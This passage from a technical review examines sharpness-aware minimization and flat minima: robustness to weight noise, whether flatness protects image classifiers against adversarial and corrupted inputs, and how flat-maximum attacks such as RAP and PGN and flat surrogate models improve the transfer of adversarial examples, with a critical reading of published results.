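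Chen and Zhou's method, XSAM, searches explicitly for the direction of the maximum. It measures the loss at points on the edge of the neighbourhood, in the plane that contains the perturbation and the last gradient, and steps away from the point with the highest loss. The angle of that point within the plane changes slowly, so XSAM measures it only occasionally. Training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs took 2.39 hours with XSAM and 2.35 with SAM. They report better accuracy than SAM and related methods across several networks and datasets. If these results hold up, earlier experiments may have failed to benefit from a stronger search because of how they used its result.

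### Large perturbations of the weights

Analogue chips store weights as physical conductances, which drift and carry noise, so the weights do change in use. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, compared SAM with training under random weight noise as ways to make networks robust to such changes. They scaled the noise to the largest weight in each filter, so that enlarging the weights would not reduce its relative effect. The table gives the percentage accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 after training with random noise.

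| Noise in training | No test noise | Test noise 0.02 | Test noise 0.05 | Test noise 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.31 | 77.24 | 56.21 | 47.09 |
| 0.05 | 78.69 | 77.65 | 70.43 | 56.55 |
| 0.08 | 77.05 | 76.24 | 70.96 | 61.36 |

Under heavy test noise, networks did best when trained with more noise than they would face in testing. Jacobson and colleagues derive a bound that allows for this, because more training noise raises the training loss but lowers the penalty term. Without test noise, training with random noise only reduced accuracy, which is consistent with its weak effect in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments.

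SAM outperformed training with random noise, at any noise level, when the test noise was small. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it did so even though its training loss under noise was higher than that of most networks trained with random noise. Its advantage must therefore have come from better generalisation rather than a better fit to the noisy training objective. SAM did poorly when the test noise was large, because it then needs large perturbations in training, and these reach points where the gradient nearly vanishes. Increasing the perturbation gradually during training reduced the problem for both methods.

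### Saving the second backward pass

Ratchatorn and Tanaka (2026), in *EMASAM*, remove SAM's extra gradient computation, so each update needs one backward pass instead of two. Their method keeps a running average of the weights from earlier updates, moves a distance ρ from this average towards the current weights, and computes its only gradient there. They describe the current weights as less stable than the average, so moving towards them substitutes for SAM's search for a higher loss. They report better accuracy than SAM.

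The tuning results raise doubts about how much the perturbation contributes. With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 81.74% at ρ = 0.01 and 82.34% at ρ = 2, the best value tried. Making the perturbation 200 times as long raised accuracy by 0.6 points, while the standard deviation over three runs at ρ = 2 was 0.54 points. Weight averaging is known to improve accuracy by itself and may account for much of the result.

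## Whether flat minima make a model robust to perturbed inputs

A network at a flat minimum keeps a low loss when its weights change a little, but an attacker changes its inputs. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023) found that networks trained with SAM on ordinary images withstand small input perturbations better than normally trained networks. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiments and explained the result by a duality between SAM and adversarial training. The improvement appears to be real at very small perturbation budgets, but it is far smaller than the improvement from adversarial training, and a flat region can also surround a wrong answer.

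### An input change as a weight change

Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W. Changing the input to x + δ changes the output by Wδ. We can get the same output from the original input by adding a matrix V to the weights instead:

$$V=\frac{W\delta x^{\top}}{\|x\|_2^2},\qquad \|V\|=\frac{\|W\delta\|_2}{\|x\|_2}$$

This works because Vx = Wδ(xᵀx)/‖x‖² = Wδ. Other weight changes also map x to Wδ, but V has the smallest Frobenius norm.

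For the linear classifier with weights (2, −1) and the input (1, −0.5), the worst perturbation at ε = 0.5 is δ = (−0.5, 0.5), which lowers the score by 1.5, from 2.5 to 1.0. Since ‖x‖² = 1.25, the equivalent weight change is −1.5 × (1, −0.5)/1.25 = (−1.2, 0.6). With the new weights, (0.8, −0.4), the original input scores 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0, the same as the perturbed input scores with the original weights.

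The identity gives a limited guarantee. If no change to W of size ρ or less can raise the loss on x by more than some amount, then no input perturbation of Euclidean length up to ρ‖x‖/‖W‖ can either, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. In the example with ρ = 0.1, this length is 0.1 × 1.12/2.24 = 0.05, while the decision boundary is 1.12 away. The guarantee also holds for a deep network whose first layer has this form, because the later layers receive only the first layer's output.

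Zhang and colleagues state the duality more loosely. They write down how a layer's output changes when its input is perturbed and when its weights are perturbed, and infer that robustness to weight perturbations should help against input perturbations.

### Where the match fails

The match no longer holds when several images share one weight perturbation, as in SAM. The matrix V changes the output for another input x′ by Wδ times (x·x′)/‖x‖². For x′ = (1, 1), which has a score of 1, the weight change in the example lowers the score by only 0.6. An attacker with the same budget could lower it by 1.5 and cause an error. A low loss under SAM's shared perturbation therefore does not rule out a high loss when each image has its own perturbation.

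In convolutional networks, a change to the first layer's weights usually can't match the effect of a change to the input, even for a single image. A typical first layer for CIFAR-10 has 1,728 weights, in 64 filters that each cover 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, while an attacker can change 3,072 pixel values independently. The layer applies the same filters at every position, so changing a filter changes its response everywhere. For most of the attacker's changes to the layer's output, no change to the filters has the same effect.

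SAM also perturbs the deeper layers, which can produce hidden features that no small change to the input would cause. Robustness to those perturbations may not help against an attacker.

The two budgets are also hard to compare, because ρ limits the change to the weights in ℓ2 norm, while ε usually limits the change to the pixels in ℓ∞ norm. How one converts to the other depends on the scale of the weights. A given input perturbation δ is equivalent to some change in the weights, and rescaling a ReLU network's layers can make that change ten times as large without altering the network's function or its adversarial examples.

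A linear classifier can become flatter without becoming more robust. Doubling its weights doubles every margin, but a weight perturbation of size ρ can reduce a margin by no more than before. The loss on correctly classified examples with large margins therefore becomes less sensitive to the weights. The decision boundary does not move, so an attacker needs the same input perturbation as before.

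### The model of robust and non-robust features

Zhang and colleagues also argue that SAM makes a classifier rely more on features that an attacker cannot easily change. Their theoretical model comes from Tsipras and colleagues. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has n + 1 features:

- The robust feature x₁ equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. A small perturbation cannot change its sign.
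- Each of the n non-robust features is a draw from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. One such feature says little about y, but many together predict it well. An attacker who shifts each of them by more than η reverses their meaning.

The classifier is linear, and R is the weight on the robust feature divided by the sum of the weights on the others. Zhang and colleagues derive this ratio for each training method:

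$$R_{\text{std}}=\frac{\ln p-\ln(1-p)}{2n\eta},\qquad R_{\text{adv}}=\frac{\eta}{\eta-\varepsilon}\,R_{\text{std}},\qquad R_{\text{SAM}}\approx\Big(1+\frac{2}{3}\rho^2\Big)R_{\text{std}}$$

With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, adversarial training multiplies the ratio by 0.1/0.05 = 2, while SAM with ρ = 0.05 multiplies it by about 1.0017.

With p = 0.95, n = 100 and an attacker that shifts each non-robust feature by 0.05, standard training gives 96.0% accuracy on clean inputs and 93.5% under attack. Adversarial training gives 95.1% and 95.0%, a loss of 0.9 points on clean inputs and a gain of 1.5 under attack. SAM's accuracies are within about 0.01 points of standard training's.

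The published formula also overstates SAM's effect. The proof replaces a factor exp(−w₁²/2n), where w₁ is the weight on the robust feature, with exp(−w₁²). Keeping the correct factor gives an increase of ρ²/(3n) instead of 2ρ²/3. With 100 non-robust features, the increase is about 0.0008%. The theorem is still right that the effect is positive.

Even the direction of the effect depends on a simplification by Zhang and colleagues, who fix the other weights at 1 and let SAM perturb only w₁. The loss in the model is the error rate, which does not change when all the weights are scaled up together. If SAM could scale up the whole classifier, a weight perturbation of fixed size would become harmless without any shift towards the robust feature. Comparing the methods at "the same radius" also compares a change in features with a change in weights. The model therefore can't explain why SAM makes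 a clear difference in real networks.

### Results at very small budgets

Zhang and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. In the table, SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, and each entry is the percentage of test images classified correctly.

| Training method | Clean | PGD, ℓ∞ budget 1/255 | AutoAttack, ℓ2 budget 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 94.5 | 37.9 | 31.7 |
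| Adam | 93.9 | 17.4 | 13.9 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.4 | 46.2 | 43.6 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7 | 56.4 | 51.8 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.5 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 128/255 | 89.2 | 84.1 | 84.8 |

Training with SAM at ρ = 0.4 gives 20 points higher accuracy under AutoAttack than training with SGD, without losing clean accuracy. AutoAttack includes a search that needs no gradients, so masked gradients are unlikely to explain the gain. SAM also does better than SGD against StAdv, an attack that distorts the image's shape instead of changing each pixel by a limited amount. Accuracy under StAdv is 54.9% with SAM, 35.2% with SGD and 82.0% with ℓ∞ adversarial training.

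These attacks are very weak, however. An ℓ2 budget of 32/255 limits the perturbation of the whole image to a Euclidean length of 0.125. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 produces a perturbation of length 1.74, about 14 times as long.

The size of the gain also depends on the baseline and the network. Zhang and colleagues introduce their results with a rise from 3.4% to 25.4% on CIFAR-100, but the 3.4% is for Adam, and SGD reached 11.4%. On CIFAR-10, SAM gained only 2.4 points over SGD with a wide ResNet and 2.9 with DeiT, a vision transformer. On Tiny-ImageNet, SAM raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 2.5% to 10.4%. ℓ∞ adversarial training reached 27.7%, but its clean accuracy was 25 points lower than SAM's.

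For SAM with ρ = 0.3 on CIFAR-10, one of their tables gives an accuracy of 47.8% under AutoAttack and another gives 57.8%, although the clean accuracy and the StAdv result are the same in both. The lower figure is more plausible, because ℓ2 PGD reduced the same network's accuracy to 53.5% and AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack.

SAM also improved robustness in semantic segmentation, where the model assigns a class to every pixel. On the VOC2012 dataset, it raised the overlap between predicted and true regions under attack from 37.7% to 40.4%. Adversarial training at ε = 1/255 reached 50.2% under attack but scored 50.8% on clean images, compared with 68.6% for SAM.

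On a text classifier for film reviews, SAM reduced the success rate of one word-swapping attack from 22.7% to 17.1% and that of another from 84.1% to 74.5%. Raina and colleagues had shown that changing a text model's confidence alone can produce similar gains, and Zhang and colleagues do not report a test with recalibrated confidence.

### Adversarial training with a small budget

Zhang and colleagues recommend SAM when clean accuracy matters most, arguing that adversarial training always reduces it. The comparison above exaggerates the loss because the adversarially trained networks were trained with a large budget but tested with a much smaller one. Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-100 with smaller budgets, which gives a fairer comparison. The attack is again AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 32/255.

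| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 76.5 | 11.4 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 78.7 | 25.4 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.5 | 77.8 | 30.1 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 16/255 | 74.3 | 57.9 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 72.1 | 58.6 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 58.3 | 52.4 |

Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 1/255 has almost twice the robust accuracy of SAM with ρ = 0.5, but loses 5.7 points of clean accuracy. With an ℓ2 budget of 16/255, the drop is 3.5 points. Raising the ℓ∞ budget to 8/255 lowers both robust and clean accuracy, so a large budget is a poor choice for this test.

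On CIFAR-10, adversarial training barely reduced clean accuracy. Wei and colleagues trained a network adversarially with an ℓ2 budget of 16/255, and it reached 94.5% clean accuracy, compared with 94.6% for standard training and 94.7% for SAM with ρ = 0.4. Under ℓ2 PGD with a budget of 32/255, the adversarially trained network had 84.5% accuracy and the SAM network 64.4%. Anyone willing to run the extra attack steps would have little reason to choose SAM for robustness here.

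### The usual budget of 8/255

Most tests on CIFAR-10 use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, 2025). Neither Wei and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report results for SAM alone at that budget. Wei and colleagues did test their networks at 2/255, and the networks' robust accuracy at 8/255 can be no higher than it was there, because every perturbation allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255.

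| Training method | CIFAR-10, PGD 1/255 (%) | CIFAR-10, PGD 2/255 (%) | CIFAR-100, PGD 2/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.6 | 8.9 | 1.7 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 56.1 | 15.6 | 6.5 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 86.4 | 75.5 | 46.6 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 86.4 | 81.3 | 52.0 |

At 8/255, the SAM networks would therefore have at most 15.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 6.5% on CIFAR-100. The true figures are probably close to zero, because doubling the budget from 1/255 to 2/255 removed almost three quarters of the CIFAR-10 accuracy. By comparison, seven-step PGD training reached 47.05% under AutoAttack in the Fast-BAT experiments. The best single-step method in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reached 42.43% with a wider network.

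Wei and colleagues also recommend SAM because it adds only one gradient computation to each update, whereas ten-step PGD adds ten. But single-step adversarial training also adds only one. Its main weakness, catastrophic overfitting, is less of a problem at small perturbation budgets. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports that plain FGSM training at 2/255 gave 90.8% clean accuracy and 74.7% under AutoAttack at the same budget. The same method collapsed to 0% at 8/255. At 2/255, SAM's clean accuracy is therefore about four points higher than that of FGSM training, but its robust accuracy is roughly 59 points lower. The networks differ in width, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

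### Flat regions around wrong answers

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured how the loss on adversarial examples responds to weight changes during adversarial training. They found that networks whose adversarial loss was flatter kept more of their robustness on new data. Researchers sometimes use evidence of this kind to link flatness with robustness in general, but it does not imply that a flat loss on clean images protects a network that has never trained on adversarial ones.

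Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, studied the clean loss directly. They concluded that flatness gives local robustness around the points where one measures it, but not global robustness. Their measure, relative sharpness, multiplies the squared length of the last layer's weights by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. For the cross-entropy loss on one example, it has a simple formula:

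$$\kappa=\|W\|^2\;\|\phi\|_2^2\;\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$$

Here W is the last layer's weight matrix, φ is the vector of features that enters it, and p_j is the probability of class j. A low κ means a flat loss. Walter and colleagues focus on the last layer because affine layers and ReLU units add no curvature, so the curvature in earlier layers comes from the last one.

The correct label does not appear in the formula. The last factor depends only on how confident the model is, so a confident wrong answer is as flat as a confident right one. With two classes, an attack that moves an input steadily from the right class to the wrong one passes through these values:

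| Probability of the correct class | Loss | Confidence factor in κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.02 |

The loss is most curved near the decision boundary and flattens again on the other side. Walter and colleagues found that gradient-based attacks on image classifiers often move examples out of sharp regions into large, flat ones where the model is confidently wrong. They call these regions the "Uncanny Valley", a name from the earlier study *The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024). They also argue that for a model to stay robust beyond the immediate neighbourhood of its data, its loss must curve sharply away from the data.

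The formula also shows how to make a model flatter without protecting it against adversarial examples. Suppose the scores of two classes differ by 2, so the confidence factor is 0.21. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten raises the difference to 20 and reduces the confidence factor to about 4 × 10⁻⁹. The squared length of the weights grows a hundredfold, but κ still becomes about 500,000 times smaller. The adversarial examples stay the same, as they did when Raina and colleagues made a text classifier extremely confident.

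### A gap in the local guarantee

The proof of the positive half of the result, that flatness ensures local robustness, is flawed. It expands the loss around an example and keeps the curvature terms but drops the first-order term, on the grounds that the gradient is zero at a minimum. Opazo (2026) points out in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* that a minimum over the training set only makes the average gradient zero, so individual examples can still have large gradients that cancel out.

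His counterexample has three training examples, all with the input x = 1. Two belong to class 1 and one to class 0, so the best-fitting model gives class 1 a probability of 2/3. At that optimum, the class-0 example pulls the weights one way and each class-1 example pulls them the other way half as hard, so the pulls cancel. Changing the input of a class-1 example from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss by 0.00232, more than 210 times the published formula's bound of 0.000011. If the tolerated rise is 0.0001, the formula certifies every perturbation up to 0.030, but this perturbation of 0.01 already raises the loss by 23 times the tolerance.

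The example with conflicting labels is easy to check, but the dropped first-order term is also large in ordinary networks. For five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, Opazo moved the features of each of 2,048 test images in the direction that raised the loss fastest. When the move was 0.1% of the features' length, the loss rose by more than the curvature term for every network and image, and the first-order term was typically 10.6 times as large as the curvature term. At 1%, the two terms were about equal, and the loss still rose by more than the curvature term in 98.3% of cases.

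Restoring the missing term gives a valid bound. For a change d in the features,

$$\text{rise in loss}\;\le\;\|g\|_2\,\|d\|_2+\frac{D^2}{8}\,\|d\|_2^2$$

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features and D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. In the counterexample, g is 0.231 and D is 0.693, so the bound on the rise at a distance of 0.01 is 0.00232, almost exactly the true value. The certified perturbation for a tolerance of 0.0001 shrinks from 0.030 to 0.0004.

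The repaired bound is very close to the actual rise for tiny changes to the features, but when the change is 1% of the features' length, the bound is typically 38 times the actual rise. It also applies to changes in features, not pixels, so a guarantee about images would require a proven limit on how fast the features can change with the pixels. Such a limit is hard to obtain for a deep network.

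Opazo found a separate problem with κ. Adding the same vector to every class's weights shifts all the scores equally, so the probabilities don't change, but it can make κ arbitrarily large. In one test on the trained networks, such a shift multiplied the curvature estimate by 100 while changing the probabilities by less than one part in a trillion. Subtracting the average weight vector from each class's weights before computing κ removes this ambiguity.

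The flaw does not affect the finding that adversarial examples often lie in flat regions. But it weakens the claim about local robustness, because low curvature protects an example only if the gradient there is also small. SAM's definition of sharpness is better in this respect, since it measures the full rise in loss within a radius, including the first-order term.

### Fog, noise and blur

Fog, sensor noise and blur make many real images worse than the training data, even without an attacker. CIFAR-10-C applies corruptions like these to the CIFAR-10 test set. Zhang and colleagues tested models on 1,000 of its images per corruption at the middle severity and averaged accuracy over nine types of corruption. SGD reached 34.9%, SAM between 32.0% and 33.9% depending on the radius ρ, and ASAM 36.7%. They emphasise that SAM did much better than ℓ∞ adversarial training, which reached 15.7%, but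 SAM was slightly worse than SGD at every radius.

The figures look doubtful. The ℓ∞ adversarially trained network classified 84.5% of clean images correctly but only 16.1% of images with changed brightness, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026), in *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, measured 78.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C for an 18-layer ResNet trained with ASAM, more than twice what Zhang and colleagues reported for ASAM. Ueno and colleagues averaged over 19 corruptions and all five severities, so the protocols differ, but a difference this large suggests an error in the earlier evaluation.

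Ueno and colleagues were mainly interested in pruning, which removes most of a network's weights to make it faster. With a fixed ρ, the average change per weight shrinks as weights disappear, so they multiply ρ by 1/√(1 − s), where s is the share of weights removed. At s = 0.9 this makes the radius about 3.2 times as large. They tested the change on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, keeping the rule for choosing which weights to remove the same in each comparison:

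| Pruning rule, 90% of weights removed | Corruption accuracy, fixed ρ (%) | Corruption accuracy, larger ρ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OBD | 39.59 | 39.84 |
| HAP | 39.36 | 40.16 |
| AdaSAP | 31.27 | 31.83 |
| MWH | 42.88 | 43.17 |

Tripling the radius added at most 0.8 points, and the standard deviations across runs ranged from 0.4 to 1.5 points. The choice of pruning rule changed accuracy by more than 11 points. Ueno and colleagues found that their pruned network had the lowest curvature and the best corruption accuracy of the four on CIFAR-10. However, that network differed from the others in both pruning rule and radius, and the experiments included no network trained with plain SGD, so they cannot show how much of the robustness came from flatness.

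## Flat regions and adversarial examples that transfer between models

An adversarial example made on one image classifier often fools another, even one with a different architecture. This transferability lets attackers fool models whose weights they cannot see. They run an attack such as PGD on a surrogate, a model whose weights they know, and submit the resulting image to the target. Researchers have strengthened such attacks by seeking flat regions of the loss, as SAM does. Some look for adversarial images around which the surrogate's loss is flat as well as high, and others train the surrogate to a flat minimum. Both approaches raise success rates, but it is less clear that flatness is the reason.

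### How researchers measure transfer

The success rate of an attack is the percentage of its adversarial examples that the target model misclassifies. In a targeted attack, an example counts only if the target model assigns it the class the attacker wanted. Most experiments use the same 1,000 ImageNet-style images from a 2017 competition and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, twice the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

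Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran dozens of attacks on a surrogate model, ResNet-50, and tested the resulting images on 12 other models. Iterative FGSM, which is PGD without the random start, fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images, VGG-16 on 36.5% and a vision transformer on 7.5%. Single-step FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images but did better than the iterative attack on VGG-16 (54.6%) and the transformer (11.9%). An attack can fit the surrogate too closely, much as a model can overfit its training data.

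The success rate includes images that the target model would have misclassified without any attack. Against an adversarially trained model, many weak attacks had success rates of about 40%, which is probably close to that model's error on clean images. None of the gradient-based attacks reached 50%.

Even these tests may favour the attacker. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) argues that the usual evaluation relies on prior knowledge that an attacker with no access to the target would lack.

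### Why a flat region might help

A transfer attack fits a perturbation to one model and applies it to new models, much as training fits weights to one set of data and applies them to new data. If flat minima help weights to generalise, flat maxima might help perturbations to transfer.

Suppose the attacker controls a single number δ, and the surrogate's loss has two peaks. A narrow peak at δ = −0.5 has height 3 and falls by 20 per unit of δ on either side. A broad peak at δ = 0.5 has height 2 and falls by 1 per unit. An attacker who maximises the surrogate's loss picks the narrow peak. If the target's loss has the same shape but lies 0.1 further to the right, it is 1 at δ = −0.5 and 1.9 at δ = 0.5, so the broad peak is the better choice for attacking the target.

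This works because the two models differ by a small shift. If the target had no peak near 0.5, the breadth of the surrogate's peak would not help. The loss must also be high across the flat region, since it can be flat where the surrogate confidently gives the right answer. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) describes keeping the loss high while seeking flatness as a significant challenge.

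### Reverse adversarial perturbation

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, turned the idea into an attack called RAP. It maximises the lowest loss in a neighbourhood of the adversarial example:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\min_{\|n\|_\infty\le r}\;\ell(\theta,\,x+\delta+n,\,y)$$

Here θ stands for the surrogate's fixed weights, and n is the reverse perturbation, which works against the attacker. In the example with two peaks and r = 0.1, the lowest nearby loss is 1 at the narrow peak and 1.9 at the broad one, so RAP chooses the broad peak. The objective matches SAM's with the signs reversed:

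| | SAM | RAP |
|---|---|---|
| Outer variable | Weights θ | Input perturbation δ |
| Outer goal | Lower the loss | Raise the loss |
| Inner variable | Weight perturbation v | Second input perturbation n |
| Inner goal | Raise the loss | Lower the loss |
| Neighbourhood | ℓ2 ball of radius ρ | ℓ∞ ball of radius r |
| Limit on the outer variable | None, only weight decay | δ of size at most ε |
| Usual inner search | One gradient step | Several sign steps |
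| Loss | Average over a batch | One image |
| Hoped-for benefit | Accuracy on new data | Success on new models |

At each iteration, RAP starts from n = 0, updates n with several steps that lower the loss, and then computes the gradient at x + δ + n to update δ. After the last iteration, the attacker submits x + δ, without n. In most experiments r was 16/255, as large as the attacker's budget, so the search covered images up to 32/255 away from the original. Qin and colleagues found that RAP usually works better if it leaves out n for the first 100 of its 400 iterations. With eight inner steps, this version needs about 2,800 gradients per image, compared with 400 for the plain attack.

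The table gives the success rates of untargeted attacks in per cent. "Momentum" is iterative FGSM with a running average of past gradients, and the RAP columns show results with the delayed start.

| Surrogate | Target | Iterative FGSM | With RAP | Momentum | With RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 79.2 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 96.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | 34.6 | 57.2 | 50.3 | 77.4 |
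| Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | 51.5 | 62.0 | 62.0 | 84.8 |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 62.5 | 76.4 |
| VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | 22.0 | 24.9 | 30.0 | 42.2 |

RAP helped in every row, but with VGG-16 as the surrogate it added almost nothing unless the attack also used momentum.

Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer. Combining RAP with momentum and several random image transformations raised the targeted success rate from ResNet-50 to a vision transformer from 3.3% to 7.4%. Against Google's Cloud Vision service, the same combination succeeded on 342 of 500 images, compared with 232 without RAP. Qin and colleagues counted a success if the target class, or one they judged similar in meaning, was among the ten labels the service returned.

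### Penalising the slope

RAP penalises the actual drop in loss near the example. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, penalised the slope instead. Their objective is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Big[\ell(x+\delta)-\lambda\max_{x'\ \text{near}\ x+\delta}\|\nabla\ell(x')\|_2\Big]$$

If the gradient has length at most G throughout the neighbourhood, moving a distance d within it lowers the loss by at most Gd. A small G therefore limits the drop that RAP searches for.

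Finding the steepest nearby point takes too long, so their attack, PGN (penalising gradient norm), samples points x′ at random. At each one it maximises ℓ(x′) − λ‖g‖, where g is the gradient at x′. Differentiating the penalty requires the Hessian, but only its product with the direction v = −g/‖g‖. PGN approximates that product by taking a short step α along v and measuring how the gradient changes:

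$$\nabla\big(\ell-\lambda\|g\|_2\big)=g+\lambda Hv\;\approx\;(1-\beta)\,g+\beta\,g^*,\qquad \beta=\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}$$

The update is a weighted average of the gradient at x′ and g*, the gradient after a small step downhill from x′. With β = 1, the update uses only g*, as RAP would after a single inner step. Ge and colleagues found β = 0.5 best.

The approximation is accurate enough in practice. For iterative FGSM attacks transferred from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, the exact penalty raised the success rate from 27.8% to 39.2%, and the approximation raised it to 37.9%. Attacking 1,000 images took 470 seconds with the exact Hessian and 96 seconds with the approximation.

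The full attack averages this update over 20 random points, uses momentum and runs for 10 iterations, for a total of 400 gradients per image. It transferred better than RAP with much less computation. All the attacks below used Inception-v3 as the surrogate, and the last target was trained on adversarial examples from several other networks.

| Target | Momentum (%) | RAP (%) | PGN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
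| Inception-v4 | 51.0 | 84.5 | 90.6 |
| ResNet-101 | 49.0 | 76.5 | 81.2 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble adversarial training | 10.9 | 31.9 | 45.3 |

### The penalty or the sampling?

PGN beats the momentum attack by 40 percentage points on Inception-v4, yet adding the slope penalty to iterative FGSM gained only about 10. PGN's sampling of 20 random points probably accounts for much of the remaining difference. Wang and colleagues' benchmark allows a rough check, because it includes an attack that penalises the slope without this sampling (GNP) and one that averages gradients over nearby points without a slope penalty (GRA). Their published averages include the surrogate, so the last column below gives averages recalculated over the 12 other models.

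| Attack from ResNet-50 | Penalises the slope | Averages over nearby points | Average success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | No | No | 33.1 |
| GNP | Yes | No | 38.9 |
| GRA | No | Yes | 65.4 |
| PGN | Yes | Yes | 68.2 |

The penalty adds 5.8 points without the sampling, but PGN leads GRA by only 2.8. GRA also dampens pixels whose gradient sign keeps changing, so the two methods differ in more than the penalty. Averaging over neighbours can itself favour broad peaks, because it raises the average loss in the neighbourhood. But it also reduces noise in the gradient, which could help even if flatness did not matter.

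RAP averaged 49.8% in the same benchmark. MEF, from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024), was the best gradient-based attack, at 75.7%. It combines a max-min objective like RAP's with more varied sampling. Wang and colleagues conclude that flat maxima tend to improve transfer. Two of them, Ge and Wang, also worked on PGN.

### Flat regions with steep surroundings

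In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that RAP may miss a truly flat region if its radius or steps are too small, and that PGN may settle on a small plateau with steep drops around it, which they call deceptive flatness. Their attack, AFA, therefore combines a penalty on the drop in loss with a penalty on the slope.

Adversarial examples made with AFA on Inception-v3 had a 95.2% success rate against Inception-v4, compared with 90.5% for PGN. Against a vision transformer, the rates were 56.7% for AFA and 50.7% for PGN. AFA led by only one percentage point against the same transformer when the examples were made on ResNet-50. AFA also computes four gradients at each sampled point, while PGN computes two.

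AFA's flatness penalties can hardly explain its improvement. When Zhang and colleagues used only the objective they had derived, the attack performed much worse, so they added the plain gradients at three neighbouring points. With their published settings, the penalties change the weight of each of the four gradients by less than 0.2%. AFA in effect averages four nearby gradients. However, two of the added points lie downhill, so raising the loss there resembles a mild form of RAP.

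Comparisons between these attacks also depend on who runs them. For transfer from Inception-v3 to the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2, Ge and colleagues measured a success rate of 31.9% for RAP, while Zhang and colleagues measured 8.3% with the same stated step sizes, radius and number of iterations. The two groups' figures for PGN are within a percentage point of each other. Wang and colleagues found that several newer attacks did not beat an older baseline, and blamed unfair comparisons in the original papers.

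### Surrogates trained to flat minima

RAP and PGN use an ordinary surrogate and measure how its loss changes as the image changes. An attacker can instead train a surrogate whose loss changes little as its weights change, and then run any attack on it. Flatness with respect to the image does not imply flatness with respect to the weights, or vice versa, even for a linear classifier.

In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) trained surrogate models with SAM at ρ = 0.3, six times the usual radius. They used a ResNet-50 surrogate to generate adversarial examples with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and attacked ten target models with them.

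| Surrogate training | ImageNet success (%) | CIFAR-10 success (%) | Training cost, ImageNet / CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, full training | 17.81 | 56.06 | 1 / 1 |
| SGD, stopped early | 19.97 | 70.16 | 0.77 / 0.36 |
| Adversarial training, tiny budget | 49.74 | 62.45 | 4 / 8 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.3 | 48.75 | 85.50 | 2 / 2 |

These gains did not come from a more accurate surrogate. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, clean accuracy was 69.84% with SGD, 70.29% with SAM at the usual radius and 67.89% with SAM at the large radius, even though the large radius gave the best transfer. Stronger weight decay made transfer worse, so regularisation in general does not explain the gains either.

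Earlier researchers thought early stopping helped because networks learn robust features first and brittle ones later. Gubri and colleagues tested this with datasets that Ilyas and colleagues had built to contain mainly robust or mainly brittle features. Early stopping helped surrogates trained on either kind, which the earlier explanation does not predict. They also found that transfer peaked just after each drop in the learning rate, when the sharpness of the surrogate's loss also fell. When they moved the drop to another epoch, the peak moved with it. This links transfer to sharpness, but a lower learning rate could affect both separately.

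They also combined the flat surrogate with attacks that work on the input side. All entries are average success rates on ImageNet at 4/255.

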